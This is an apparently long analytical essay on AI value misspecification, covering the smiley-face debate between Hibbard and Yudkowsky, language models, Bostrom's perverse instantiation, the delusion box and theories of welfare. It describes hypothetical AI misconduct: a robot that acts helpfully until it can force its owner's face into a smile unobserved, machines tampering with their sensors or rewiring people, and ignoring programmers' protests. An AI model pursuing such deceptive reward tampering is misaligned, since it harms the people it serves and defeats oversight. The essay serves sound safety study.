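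The distinction is less effective against the argument from consensus. A machine rewarded for labelling things as people do has the right task, and a capable one could probably predict people's labels for almost anything they might see. The difficulty is then how the machine recognises agreement. Yudkowsky suggested that in the two-layer design Hibbard had adopted by then, where people's agreement trains the recogniser, tiny loudspeakers repeating "Yes! Good job!" might replace the tiny faces.

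Yudkowsky showed that intelligence does not guarantee the right category, but not that a wrong one is likely, much less one that includes molecular smiley faces. Every smile in the training photographs has skin around it, so a network might well learn to require skin. It would then reject molecular faces while accepting something else that nobody has thought of. Some readers who shared his general worry disliked the example for this reason. One preferred the example of a machine that makes everyone deeply content by putting a drug in the water supply.

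### Legg's objection

In the comments on *Magical Categories*, Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, agreed that rewarding a machine for happy faces was a bad idea because the goal is too shallow to capture what its designers intend. But he held that intelligence depends on forming deep and reliable abstractions. He argued that a superintelligent machine might fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal, but would not do so because it failed to distinguish smiling faces from happy people.

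Yudkowsky replied that the issue was again classification. Someone with burns over half their face has an unusual smile, and a superintelligence would know this, but knowing it would not settle whether the smile counts. Objects also don't come with a single correct abstraction. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and something that people buy and sell. He added that if the machine did clearly distinguish smiles from happiness, Hibbard's position would be worse, because the machine was rewarded for smiles and would go on pursuing them.

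Both men thought that a machine could understand happiness and still pursue smiles, but they disagreed about whether it could acquire such a goal by mistake. The answer depends on whether the goal is set before or after the machine learns good abstractions, and in 2008 nobody knew which would come first. If engineers set the goal early, using a weak recogniser, Legg's point is little reassurance, because the machine learns deep abstractions only afterwards. The mistake is much less likely if a machine that already has good abstractions helps to define the goal.

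### Whether language models refute the argument

Large language models reopened the question because they acquired a broad grasp of human concepts while still far from superintelligent. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) cited OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, as evidence that one part of the problem was easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected.

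Barnett claimed that MIRI's researchers had expected difficulty producing a function that engineers could consult to find roughly what value people would give a described outcome. He did not claim that they had expected machines to remain ignorant of human values, or that GPT-4 cares about anyone. A machine could understand human values without reporting them truthfully, or at all. GPT-4 answers when asked, and Barnett judged its answers to be approaching those of an average person.

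He had some evidence of what people used to expect. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee such language ability so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky had replied "Well said" to a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

*Magical Categories* supports Barnett too. Yudkowsky wrote in it that the real problem was "one of communication", meaning how to convey the boundaries of categories such as "good" that no training data can fully mark out. He mocked the idea that training a neural network on winning and losing games could produce a chess program. DeepMind's AlphaGo later did something close to this for the board game Go. One of its networks learned from expert games and then from the wins and losses of its own games, and it beat the strongest open-source Go program 85% of the time without looking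 ahead. But the network could produce as many correct labels as it needed because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won, and there are no such rules for happiness.

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never expected a superintelligence to have difficulty predicting what people would approve of. He said the difficulty was getting the right thing into the machine's preferences, and that the complexity of human values made this harder because there was more to get right. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of such a machine but are not the obstacle to building one. Barnett answered that this missed his point, since he had never claimed that Yudkowsky expected prediction to be difficult.

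Yudkowsky wrote plainly in the 2006 emails that a superintelligence could tell smiley faces from smiles, so he did not change his story after GPT-4 appeared. But *Magical Categories* also argues that labelled examples will not convey the intended category, and language models have learned a good approximation to many such categories from human text. This is evidence against the essay's more pessimistic passages and for Hibbard's claim that a capable learner can pick up the human consensus.

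Some of the disagreement was about what the machine should learn. GPT-4 can report what people say they value. Yudkowsky also cared about what they would value if they knew more and had thought for longer, and in his email of June 2006 he already suggested that he might then want to change some of the training labels. Barnett replied that this was an ideal to hope for, and that Yudkowsky himself set a much lower standard when he discussed how to avoid human extinction. The difference hardly matters for molecular smiley faces, because nobody would need long reflection to reject them.

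The exchange also included an argument about how much it helps to have a model that can be consulted. Engineers could now describe a complicated goal in very few words, by writing a program that asks GPT-4 which outcome is best. One critic replied that a program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers is just as short. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while a language model can assess thousands of plans given all the details. A more serious objection was that better knowledge of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. A model with an excellent concept of happiness also has an excellent concept of a smile and of a high rating from a user. The important question is whether training will select happiness as the goal instead of smiles or ratings, and the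 quality of the model's concepts does not determine that.

### What a model can answer and what it is trained to pursue

Suppose the household robot contains a language model, and someone asks it whether a planet covered in molecular smiley faces would be a happy one. It says no and gives sensible reasons. If the robot's reward still comes from the old smile detector, this answer doesn't change the reward, and the robot's understanding of happiness only helps it produce smiles. For that understanding to affect the reward, the engineers have to replace the detector with the model's judgement, so that the robot earns +1 when the model judges the owner to be happy. Barnett's argument points towards this use of the model. Replacing the detector removes the crude recogniser that Yudkowsky attacked, but the outcome then depends on how good the model's judgements remain when another system is searching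 for ways to score well on them.

The robot's answer about the smiley faces is also weaker evidence than it looks, because text about molecular smiley faces is probably in the training data. Language models learn from web text, and *Magical Categories* has been on the web since 2008, along with long discussions of it. A fair test would need an equally strange case that nobody has written about, which is hard to arrange because someone has to invent it.

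Quintin Pope, who studies how values form in people and AI systems, doubted that trained systems pursue their training scores at all. His *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) responds to a podcast in which Yudkowsky offered a "wild guess" that a language model trained hard to predict humans might come to like tiny things that technically count as human and are much easier to predict. This is the same idea as the molecular smiley face, with prediction in place of reward. Pope replied that these models predict text without having prediction as a goal, much as water runs downhill without looking for cleverer ways to get lower. He reported that when a prompt tells a model it can influence its own future training texts, the model chooses according to the role the prompt has given it, rather than simply choosing the texts that are easiest to predict.

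Pope also argued that a system develops a preference for something only if it is rewarded for it, so designers should avoid rewarding bad actions. He admitted that this is not easy, because designers often don't know the exact shape of the reward functions that modern systems learn from. A robot that learns purely by trial and error can't have been rewarded for molecular smiley faces if it has never made one. But Hibbard's machine plans by forecasting, so it could find that they score well without making any. Pope's argument is a good reason not to assume that every trained system is a single-minded maximiser, but it does little to defend a design that deliberately makes the machine a maximiser.

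Another of Pope's objections applies to the huge number of possible categories. Yudkowsky said in the podcast that the space of possible minds is very wide and that humans occupy a tiny part of it. Pope answered that the size of such a space is a poor guide to what people will build. He argued that real data fill only thin regions of the space that contains them, and that training leads different networks to similar results. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 of a network's nearly 30 million parameters. By the same reasoning, almost none of the 2^(2^65536) categories are ones a real network would ever learn.

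This is a fair criticism of any argument that relies on the count alone, but it does not show that networks learn the categories people want, since similar networks can share a mistake. Pope notes that ordinary training has a strong bias towards simple solutions, but that bias might favour the wrong category here, because a curve under two dots is simpler than a smile on a living face. More reassuringly, he notes that the training data consist largely of human writing, which pushes models towards sorting things as people do. Training on photographs of smiles alone would push them that way much less.

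Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares still argue by parable and analogy in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The same complaint could be made about the tanks and the smiley faces. The argument about categories is easier to test than most, at least for present systems, because researchers can train a recogniser, show it strange cases and compare its labels with people's. They cannot yet test the cases that only a superintelligence could create, which worried Yudkowsky most.

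Yudkowsky also considered a machine whose category covered every human expression that Hibbard would call a smile and nothing else. This would not have satisfied him, because the machine could still raise its score by fixing human faces in a permanent smile.

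## Why a machine might cause smiles without causing happiness

Yudkowsky's second argument assumes that the recogniser works just as Hibbard wanted. While the machine is weak, Yudkowsky writes, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work correctly. Once it is far more intelligent than people and has its own molecular machinery, it fixes their faces in permanent smiles and starts copying them.

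This machine identifies smiles correctly. The recogniser should have rejected a molecular smiley face, but a fixed smile is on a real human face. The problem is how the machine causes the smile. A joke makes people smile by amusing them, and the designers care about the amusement. The machine's score depends only on the smile, so a method that produces smiles without amusement scores just as well. Surgeons have already used an electric current to make a patient smile and laugh without feeling amused.

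Hibbard could answer that his design also used voices and body language, so a fixed grin with a screaming voice would score badly. But the machine would then only have to control the voice and posture as well. He could also say that nobody who knew how the machine had produced the expression would call it a smile. That may be true, but applying this standard would change the goal set out in the 2001 column. The recogniser would have to examine how an expression was produced as well as the face, and its designers would have to specify which ways of producing it count.

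The copying also depends on the assumption that the score adds up smiles regardless of whose they are. A machine that valued people the way a mother values each of her children, as in Hibbard's image, would have no obvious reason to add faces, though this gives less protection to the faces that already exist.

### When pleasing people stops being the best plan

The household robot shows how the same goal can produce good service and then something horrible. All the numbers in this example are invented. The robot's score is the number of minutes its owner spends smiling over the next 1,000 days. Good cooking and good jokes bring 40 minutes a day. The robot could instead implant a device that holds the owner's facial muscles in a smile for all 1,440 minutes of the day. If the attempt fails, the owner has the robot switched off and it scores nothing more. With a probability p that the attempt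 succeeds, the two plans are worth

pleasing the owner: 40 × 1,000 = 40,000

direct control: p × 1,440 × 1,000 = 1,440,000p

and they are equal when p = 40/1,440 = 1/36, or about 2.8%.

| Chance that direct control works | Pleasing the owner | Direct control | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40,000 | 0 | pleasing |
| 1% | 40,000 | 14,400 | pleasing |
| 2.8% (1/36) | 40,000 | 40,000 | equal |
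| 5% | 40,000 | 72,000 | direct control |
| 90% | 40,000 | 1,296,000 | direct control |

The robot is a model servant while the implant's chance of success is below 1/36, but tries the implant once the chance is higher. Its goal and its understanding of the owner are the same in both cases. Better service raises the threshold, but not enough to rule out the implant. If the robot doubled the owner's smiling to 80 minutes a day, the threshold would be 5.6%. Even an owner who smiled through all 16 waking hours would be safe only until the chance of success reached two-thirds.

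A robot that looks ahead would not act at a 5% chance of success if it expected better odds later. Suppose its chance will rise to 90% in 100 days. Acting now yields 72,000 expected smiles. Waiting yields 100 × 40 = 4,000 from the days of service, plus 0.9 × 900 × 1,440 = 1,166,400 from the implant, for a total of 1,170,400. So the robot keeps cooking, and the smiles from cooking make up about 0.3% of the total it expects.

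The reader of *Magical Categories* who doubted that the machine would give any warning was thinking of this kind of patience. In that reader's view, the machine behaves well mainly to mislead its programmers, whereas Yudkowsky supposed that it does so because it has no other way to get smiles. It might even tell the programmers that it understood the morality behind its training.

A short-sighted robot, by contrast, tries the implant as soon as its chance of success passes 1 in 36, when it will almost certainly fail and give itself away. Hibbard wanted his machine to be patient so that it would not make people smile now in ways that made them frown later, but in this example patience also gives the robot a reason to wait until nobody can interfere.

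Counting no more than 40 minutes a day would remove the robot's reason to use the implant only if good service brought 40 minutes every day. But owners have bad days. If service reaches the limit on 95% of days and the implant, once it is safe to use, reaches it on 99%, the robot still does better with the implant. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, made a similar objection to limited goals, as John Danaher explains in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A machine told to make a million paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, so it always has a reason to do more.

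The engineers could instead tell the robot to accept any plan with at least a 90% chance of reaching the limit. Both plans would pass, and the goal would give no reason to prefer either. Bostrom thought this insufficient too, since nothing guarantees that the machine will pick the method a person would have picked. In *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of his book, some members were less worried. They argued that people settle for an answer that is good enough, and that sensibly built machines would do the same. That would be a real improvement, because a robot that takes the first adequate plan it finds will usually come to dinner before surgery, whereas a maximiser keeps searching until it finds surgery.

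### Bostrom's three goals

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes what he calls perverse instantiation, in which a machine satisfies the goal its programmers stated in a way that defeats their purpose. In his first example, the programmers give a machine the goal "Make us smile", and it paralyses human facial muscles "into constant beaming smiles". Danaher suggests that people have habits of thought that filter out such methods, so they think of jokes when asked how to make someone smile. A machine without those filters might rate jokes as slow and unreliable.

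The programmers then amend the goal to "make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles". This rules out paralysis, so the machine produces the same smiles by stimulating the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If the programmers also banned interfering with the brain, the machine could still use threats, which are enough to make Underhill say he is happy in Williamson's story. After each ban, the machine switches to the next best method, which the programmers may not have thought of.

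The third goal, "make us happy", is a bigger change because it specifies happiness itself instead of a sign of it, so frozen faces and frightened smiles no longer count. In Bostrom's example, the machine now implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains and leaves them in permanent bliss. This is wireheading a person, which means producing pleasure, or signs of it, by acting directly on the brain instead of improving the person's life. The people may really feel wonderful, so the machine has succeeded if happiness is only a pleasant feeling. Anyone who calls it a failure thinks the programmers wanted something more that their goal left out.

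A commenter in *Superintelligence 12* proposed a goal that he thought no machine could pervert: make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. He argued that a machine that could not understand the second half of this sentence could not understand "make ten paperclips" either. The proviso works well for paperclips, because a paperclip machine should not change anything else. It is harder to use for happiness, because a machine meant to make people happier must change their lives. The proviso then has to separate the changes people would welcome from the ones they would not, and any such proviso would have trouble with an electrode that makes people welcome having it.

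All of these examples need a machine with extraordinary powers. In an interview for Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), Bostrom described the machine "taking control of the world around us" as part of the same plan as paralysing our faces. Danaher was unsure what to make of the argument. He thought that with a machine more capable than any that exists, it is hard to say how far-fetched a possibility must be before we can ignore it.

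### A machine that maximises pleasure

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) examines the pleasure goal in more detail, starting with neuroscience. On the account it cites, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions, called hedonic hotspots, add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. The taste of chocolate is one pattern of brain activity, and the pleasure in it is additional activity that a hotspot triggers.

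If designers define pleasure in this way, a powerful machine has at least two ways to maximise it. It could use drugs, surgery or molecular machinery to add the greatest possible gloss to every sensation people have, so that a stubbed toe would be as delightful as a wedding. Or it could add the gloss only to one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying still on the ground.

Designers who wanted to include other kinds of mind might define pleasure more broadly, as anything that works as a reward signal in a brain or a computer. The machine would then not need people to meet its goal. It could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward signal at the maximum. This result resembles the galaxy of molecular smiley faces, but it comes from the definition of the goal rather than a recogniser's error.

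Muehlhauser and Helm also considered a machine that satisfies people's desires. This goal is closer to high reported satisfaction, and to Hibbard's reason for choosing happiness, which was that people are the best judges of their own interests. They expected such a machine to change people's desires. A person's desires are often inconsistent, so no possible world satisfies them all, and different people's desires conflict, as when two candidates both want to win the same election. The machine could remove both problems by rewiring everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground, and everyone would then sincerely report the highest satisfaction.

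The argument is strongest against a goal stated as a single quantity for a machine to maximize. Muehlhauser and Helm show that such a goal contains no reason against choosing the ground over the wedding, though they don't show that a machine would choose it, and they say nobody can predict exactly what it would do. To supply a reason, the designers would have to add whatever people value besides pleasure, and Muehlhauser and Helm think that list is long and that nobody has written it.

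### Fooling the camera and changing the owner

The household robot can earn reward more easily than with any implant by taping a photograph of its smiling owner over its own camera. The smile detector then registers a smile every few seconds, even when the owner is out. This is self-delusion, because the robot alters its own inputs and leaves the world unchanged. The implant instead alters the person whose reactions supply the reward, which Hibbard later called corrupting the reward generator.

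Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011) modeled self-delusion mathematically with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which Hibbard (2012) explains in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Normally a machine acts on the world and receives an observation in return. With the box, the machine chooses a function d along with each act, and d changes what it observes. If the observation from the world is o, the machine receives d(o), and it may choose a d that turns every observation into the best one possible.

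Would a machine use the box? Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let P be the probability, in the machine's own estimate, that the box exists and works, and let r be the average reward it can earn honestly if so. Using the box brings a reward of 1 whenever the box works, so its value is at least P. The value of not using it is at most

rP + (1 − P)

which generously assumes perfect reward in the case where there is no box. The first quantity is larger whenever P is greater than 1/(2 − r). If honest work earns an average of 0.6, the machine will certainly prefer the box once it is more than about 71% sure that it works. At an honest average of 0.9 the figure is about 91%. A machine that explores can become as sure as it likes, so in the end it uses the box.

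Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs. The arguments cover machines that learn from reward, machines that seek a goal defined by what they observe, machines that try to predict their next observation, and AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking machine that Marcus Hutter (2005) defined and that no real computer could run. Hutter had proved that AIXI makes the best possible use of its experience to gain reward, so greater intelligence does not prevent the problem. Daniel Dewey (2011) concluded more broadly, in Hibbard's summary, that machines that learn from reward will alter their surroundings to obtain it, whether or not this achieves what their designers wanted. The photograph and the implant are both examples of this.

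A machine can avoid the box if its score depends on its model of the world instead of directly on its sensor readings. Hibbard explains this with his dogs. He can't see them while he is writing, but he is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about the dogs, not about seeing them, so a film of happy dogs would not reassure him if he thought his own were ill. A robot built on this plan uses its observations to model the house, including the owner's face, and calculates its score from the model. When it considers taping a photograph over the camera, the model predicts that the owner's real face will stay the same. The photograph would therefore not raise the robot's score, and it would make the owner's face harder to observe.

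The same robot can then consider the implant. Its model predicts that the owner's real face will smile all day, and the prediction is correct. So the change that removes the motive for fooling itself does nothing about the motive for altering the owner, and it gives the robot a reason to keep its picture of the owner accurate while it does so. Which shortcuts pay depends on what the score measures:

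| What the score measures | Photograph over the camera | Fixing the owner's face | Stimulating the owner's pleasure centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the camera reports | pays | pays | pays if the owner smiles |
| The owner's real smiles | does not pay | pays | pays if the owner smiles |
| The owner's real pleasure | does not pay | does not pay | pays |

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) offers a separate remedy for each of the two problems. He also equates corrupting the reward generator with Bostrom's perverse instantiation. These overlap heavily, but Bostrom's term is broader. It also covers a machine that is told to maximise reward signals and builds trillions of tiny minds, without altering anyone whose reactions it was supposed to learn from.

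The machine in the 2001 column belongs in the first row, since its reward is the output of a simpler machine. It could satisfy itself with a photograph and leave humanity alone, which would disappoint its makers but not be a disaster. Muehlhauser and Helm suspected that such a machine might never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its hardware. Their argument was instead about machines whose goals concern the state of the world. According to Danaher, Bostrom was less reassured, because a machine that has seized its reward signal still needs power and protection to keep the signal high, and it might take everything within reach to secure them.

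### Would it go ahead if it understood?

Many people doubt the premise of these stories, that a machine could understand brain surgery and molecular engineering but miss that people do not want paralysed faces. Richard Loosemore (2014) developed this doubt into an argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He wrote that if a person seriously proposed to make humanity happy by rewiring everyone to enjoy sitting in bottles, most of us would question that person's sanity. He saw no reason to call a machine superintelligent for making the same proposal.

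Loosemore then argued that the machine would need contradictory beliefs about its own reasoning. It would know that its abstract terms fit the world loosely, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short. When it announces the plan, its programmers tell it that a design error has led it to a conclusion they never intended. According to Loosemore, the stories work only if the machine answers that it doesn't care. It must therefore treat its conclusion as beyond question while knowing that its conclusions are often wrong. He called this supposed assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thought a machine with this contradiction in its design would notice the fault and rewrite itself to be safe. In another version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he claimed only that it would become less unstable and "(probably)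 safer".

A critic replied in the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* that Yudkowsky's machine does not need to be certain of anything. It can correctly conclude from its programmers' protests that they now regard its goal as a mistake, but its behaviour stays the same because they did not program it to do what they want. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had made this point in the title of a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", which he recommended to a doubter in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. Similarly, a salesman on commission may know that a customer needs a smaller car, but knowing this does not change what he earns by selling the larger one.

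Which side is right depends on how the machine gets its goal. If its score is a count of real smiles, the plan to paralyse faces involves no false belief, and the programmers' horror is not evidence that the faces will fail to smile. Hibbard's first machine, with its hard-wired recogniser, is of this kind, so Loosemore's argument does not apply to it. If the goal is the word "happiness", and the machine has to work out what the word means, then "people in bottles are happy" is a belief about happiness, and protests are evidence against it. A machine that ignored them would be reasoning badly, as Loosemore said. He was wrong to treat both machines as the second kind, and Bensinger's phrase is misleading if applied to both as if they were the first kind.

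In the comments, Bensinger argued that the order of events makes it hard to build only the second kind, the same problem that Legg's objection faced. An early machine may be able to design a better one before it understands human values, and engineers have to give it a goal before then. His opponent objected that he had created this difficulty himself by separating the goal from everything else the machine learns, and that a machine whose moral sense grew with its other abilities would improve at ethics as it improved at engineering. Another commenter pointed out that a machine free to revise its goal could redefine "happy" as a counter that always goes up. Bensinger added that people can reward progress in arithmetic because they can check the answers, but they have no comparable test for progress in understanding what people care about.

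His argument about order is somewhat weaker than it was in 2013, because engineers can now use a language model's understanding of human values when they set a goal.

Loosemore's second objection was to the kind of machine his opponents assumed, which has explicit statements about the world and an explicit goal, and calculates how well each possible outcome serves that goal. Nobody had built such a machine with general intelligence. In the alternative he favoured, a very large number of weak constraints settle against one another, so that no single statement of the goal can ruin everything. He cited the roughly seven billion people alive as working examples. People show that a mind can be intelligent without maximising one number, but they are weaker evidence that such a mind will be kind, since some people are unkind.

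Yudkowsky warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore made his sharpest point by asking why a machine that must check with its programmers before it acts would operate on their brains before asking. The two men were describing different designs. A machine that maximises approval could get it by altering the programmers' brains, just as one that maximises smiles could get them by altering its owner's face. But if the machine must ask before carrying out any plan, it has to ask before the surgery too. It then gains nothing by rewiring the programmers unless getting permission is also one of its goals.

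The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* defends a design of roughly the second sort. Its goal is a system that follows instructions safely, and the most important motive is a disposition to reject rogue options. Such a system should mostly lack long-term ambitions for the world. The essay accepts that odd motives are dangerous in a machine that optimises the whole future, but argues that safe instruction-following can survive many more errors. A household robot of this kind might have a poor idea of happiness and still not tamper with its owner's face to produce a smile, because it does not act on plans that its owner would forbid. Hibbard wanted everything his machine did to come from its love of human happiness, so if it loved the wrong thing, no other motive would stop it.

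## Whether such outcomes would be worse than extinction

Critics of Hibbard's machine describe disasters that differ a great deal in what happens to people. In one, the machine fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles and no people remain. In another, people are alive with their faces fixed in a smile, whatever they feel. In a third, people get constant pleasure from electrodes and little else. In the last, people report satisfaction because the machine has frightened them or talked them into it, or because it has kept only those who were easy to satisfy.

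To compare these outcomes with extinction on a scale of welfare, it is natural to put extinction at zero, because the dead have no welfare. A life can fall below zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of someone in terrible, permanent agony, whose life is worse for them than no life at all. Suppose an ordinary life scores 50. A life that scores 10 is a great loss to someone who could have had the ordinary one, but it is still better for them than death, whereas a life that scores −40 is worse for them than death.

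Extinction would prevent all the good lives that might have come later, but so would a machine that permanently fixed everyone's face in a smile. Since both outcomes involve this loss, which one is worse depends mainly on the lives each contains.

### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a finer division, but Parfit's is enough to show why people disagree about these outcomes.

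Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person actually gets what they want. A man who wants loyal friends does not have what he wants if his friends deceive him into thinking they are loyal. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people apart from the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. The list can also include pleasure.

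Desire theorists have to say which desires count, and this matters here because a machine could change what people want. Parfit imagined a free and highly addictive drug. The addict wakes every morning with a strong desire for it, gets no pleasure from taking it, and suffers badly without it. If satisfying more desires always made a life better, people would have a reason to become addicted. Many desire theorists therefore prioritize what people want for their lives as a whole, or what they would want if they knew all the facts.

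| Outcome | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective-list theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of smiles, no people | zero | zero | zero |
| Living people with fixed smiles | far below zero if they suffer | very bad, since they can do almost nothing they want | very bad, since they lose nearly everything on the list |
| Constant induced pleasure | excellent | bad by people's earlier desires, good by any new ones the electrode creates | poor, but above zero if pleasure counts for enough |
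| Satisfaction reported under pressure | bad, because of the fear | bad | bad |
| Satisfaction reported after persuasion | good if the contentment is real | depends on whether the new desires count | poor if it rests on false beliefs |
| Satisfaction reported by selected people | good for those who remain | good for those who remain | possibly good for those who remain |

The first outcome is no worse than extinction on any of the theories, because humans would be extinct and the tiny pictures would have no feelings or desires.

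The last outcome could come about through fear, persuasion or selection. People who report satisfaction out of fear, like Underhill in Williamson's story, may still have lives that are better than none. A woman persuaded by a machine to love a small and isolated life may be sincerely content, and a hedonist then has no complaint on her behalf. If the machine selects for contented people by killing the discontented, as Hibbard feared a reward for average happiness might encourage, the harm falls on those it kills. If it only arranges for cheerful children to be born, everyone who exists may live well by all three theories. Anyone who still objects must appeal to something other than their welfare, such as the view that a machine should not decide who will exist.

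### Suffering that does not show

The fixed smile is the outcome most likely to be worse than death, because a person whose face the machine controls could be in agony without lowering the machine's score. Surgical patients can suffer similar hidden agony. Anaesthetists often give them a drug that paralyses the muscles, and if the anaesthetic fails, they may feel the operation but be unable to move or cry out.

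The machine does not aim to make people suffer, but its goal gives it no reason to prefer a painless method. If the most efficient way to produce smiles also left people unconscious, they would feel nothing, and the outcome would be about as bad as extinction. But suppose that one implant is painless and holds a smile for 1,439 minutes a day, while another is excruciating and holds it for all 1,440. The machine would choose the second because it adds a minute of smiling a day.

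The machine also has a reason to keep these people alive, because its goal refers to living people and it loses part of its score whenever one dies. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips or pictures of smiles gains nothing from human beings as such, and it may kill them to use their atoms or to stop them from interfering. The incentive to keep people alive protects them while their lives are good, but it also prolongs lives that are worse than death.

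One of Hibbard's own precautions illustrates the difficulty. During the argument in June 2006, he said that a fair test of his idea should have the machine value a dead person at the "maximally unhappy value", so that it would have no motive for killing unhappy people. On a scale from −10 to 10, death scores −10, the same as the worst possible misery. The machine can never gain points by letting someone die, even a dying patient in hopeless pain, because the scale cannot rate any life as worse than death. If it mistakes a paralysed smile for perfect happiness, it counts that person's death as a loss of 20 points.

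He also wanted the machine to combine people's happiness, for example by averaging it, so that it had no motive simply to change the number of people. This condition limits the damage because the machine would have no reason to copy people with fixed smiles.

### The case for induced pleasure

Constant induced pleasure is bad only if welfare includes something besides pleasure, and hedonists deny that it does. It is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoys it. If friendship and work are good for people because people enjoy them, then people's lives are better with an electrode that gives them more enjoyment than either.

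In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a soul waiting to be born can choose eighty years of a very fulfilling human life, or the life of an oyster that feels faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. If only the amount of pleasure matters, a long enough oyster life must be better than the human one. Many people reject the oyster's life however long it is, but a few accept it. Induced bliss is easier to accept than the oyster's life because the pleasure is intense.

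The most famous objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. Once inside, you don't know that the experiences are artificial. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, and he concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel. Most people do refuse. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) found that 66 of 79 students preferred reality.

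Some people who refused to enter Nozick's experience machine had reasons that he had said to set aside. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study showed signs of rejecting the terms of the example, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people, which are reasons to stay out of the machine but don't show that doing so is better for the person who refuses.

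Felipe De Brigard (2010) suggested that people also refuse to enter an experience machine because they prefer to keep whatever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. He asked people to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave it. 87% chose to stay when reality meant a maximum-security prison, and 50% chose to stay when it meant life as a millionaire in Monaco. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, more people should have left for Monaco. But Weijers warned against a close comparison with his own figures, because the groups and conditions differed, and De Brigard's prison group had only 24 people. Leaving the machine might also mean losing every relationship the person had.

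Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger named Boris, who has spent half his life in reality and half in the machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences. When asked which life would be better for Boris from now on, 54.5% of people chose the machine. This may not support hedonism, because the machine also offered Boris far more pleasure, and people who value reality could have chosen it for that reason. Rowland therefore made both lives equally happy in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), and 73 of 81 people chose reality.

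Hedonists can object that Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. He replied that the participants also explained their choices, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that, in comparisons of this kind, people may admire the real life because it helps others and then mistake this for a benefit to the person living it. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard again argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse.

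Rowland's explanation fits the results best. He thinks many people value contact with reality for its own sake but give pleasure more weight, so they will accept a false life if it is much more pleasant. People's opinions can't prove what welfare consists in, but these give little support to hedonism and also suggest that a very pleasant false life could be good.

None of these studies compared the machine with death. People who refuse to plug in think reality would be better for them, but they wouldn't necessarily rather die than live in the machine. De Brigard's prison case comes closest, since nearly everyone preferred the machine to life in prison, which many prisoners prefer to death. Status quo bias may have contributed to that preference, but the result doesn't support the idea that constant pleasure is worse than extinction.

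An electrode also provides less than Nozick's machine does, because it gives people pleasure without the illusion of having friends or finishing novels. But it need not deceive anyone. When Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel better without changing what they perceive, the share who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. Someone who takes the pill can still go to work and see friends, however, and an AI that maximises pleasure would have no reason to let people do either.

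### Wanting the current and liking it

Nozick could assume that his experience machine works perfectly, but researchers who have put electrodes into brains have found it difficult to produce pleasure and to recognise it.

James Olds and Peter Milner (1954) implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on a brief current. When the electrode was in certain places, the rats pressed the lever repeatedly, and they largely stopped when the current no longer came. This shows only that the rats would work for the current. Many people concluded that the researchers had found the brain's pleasure centre, but they were inferring a feeling from behaviour, as an observer does from a smile.

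The psychiatrist Robert Heath later gave human patients a button. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes one of them, a 24-year-old man known as patient B-19, whom Heath was trying to cure of depression and of his attraction to men. B-19 pressed the button about 1,500 times in three hours. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure and warmth and protested vigorously when the session ended.

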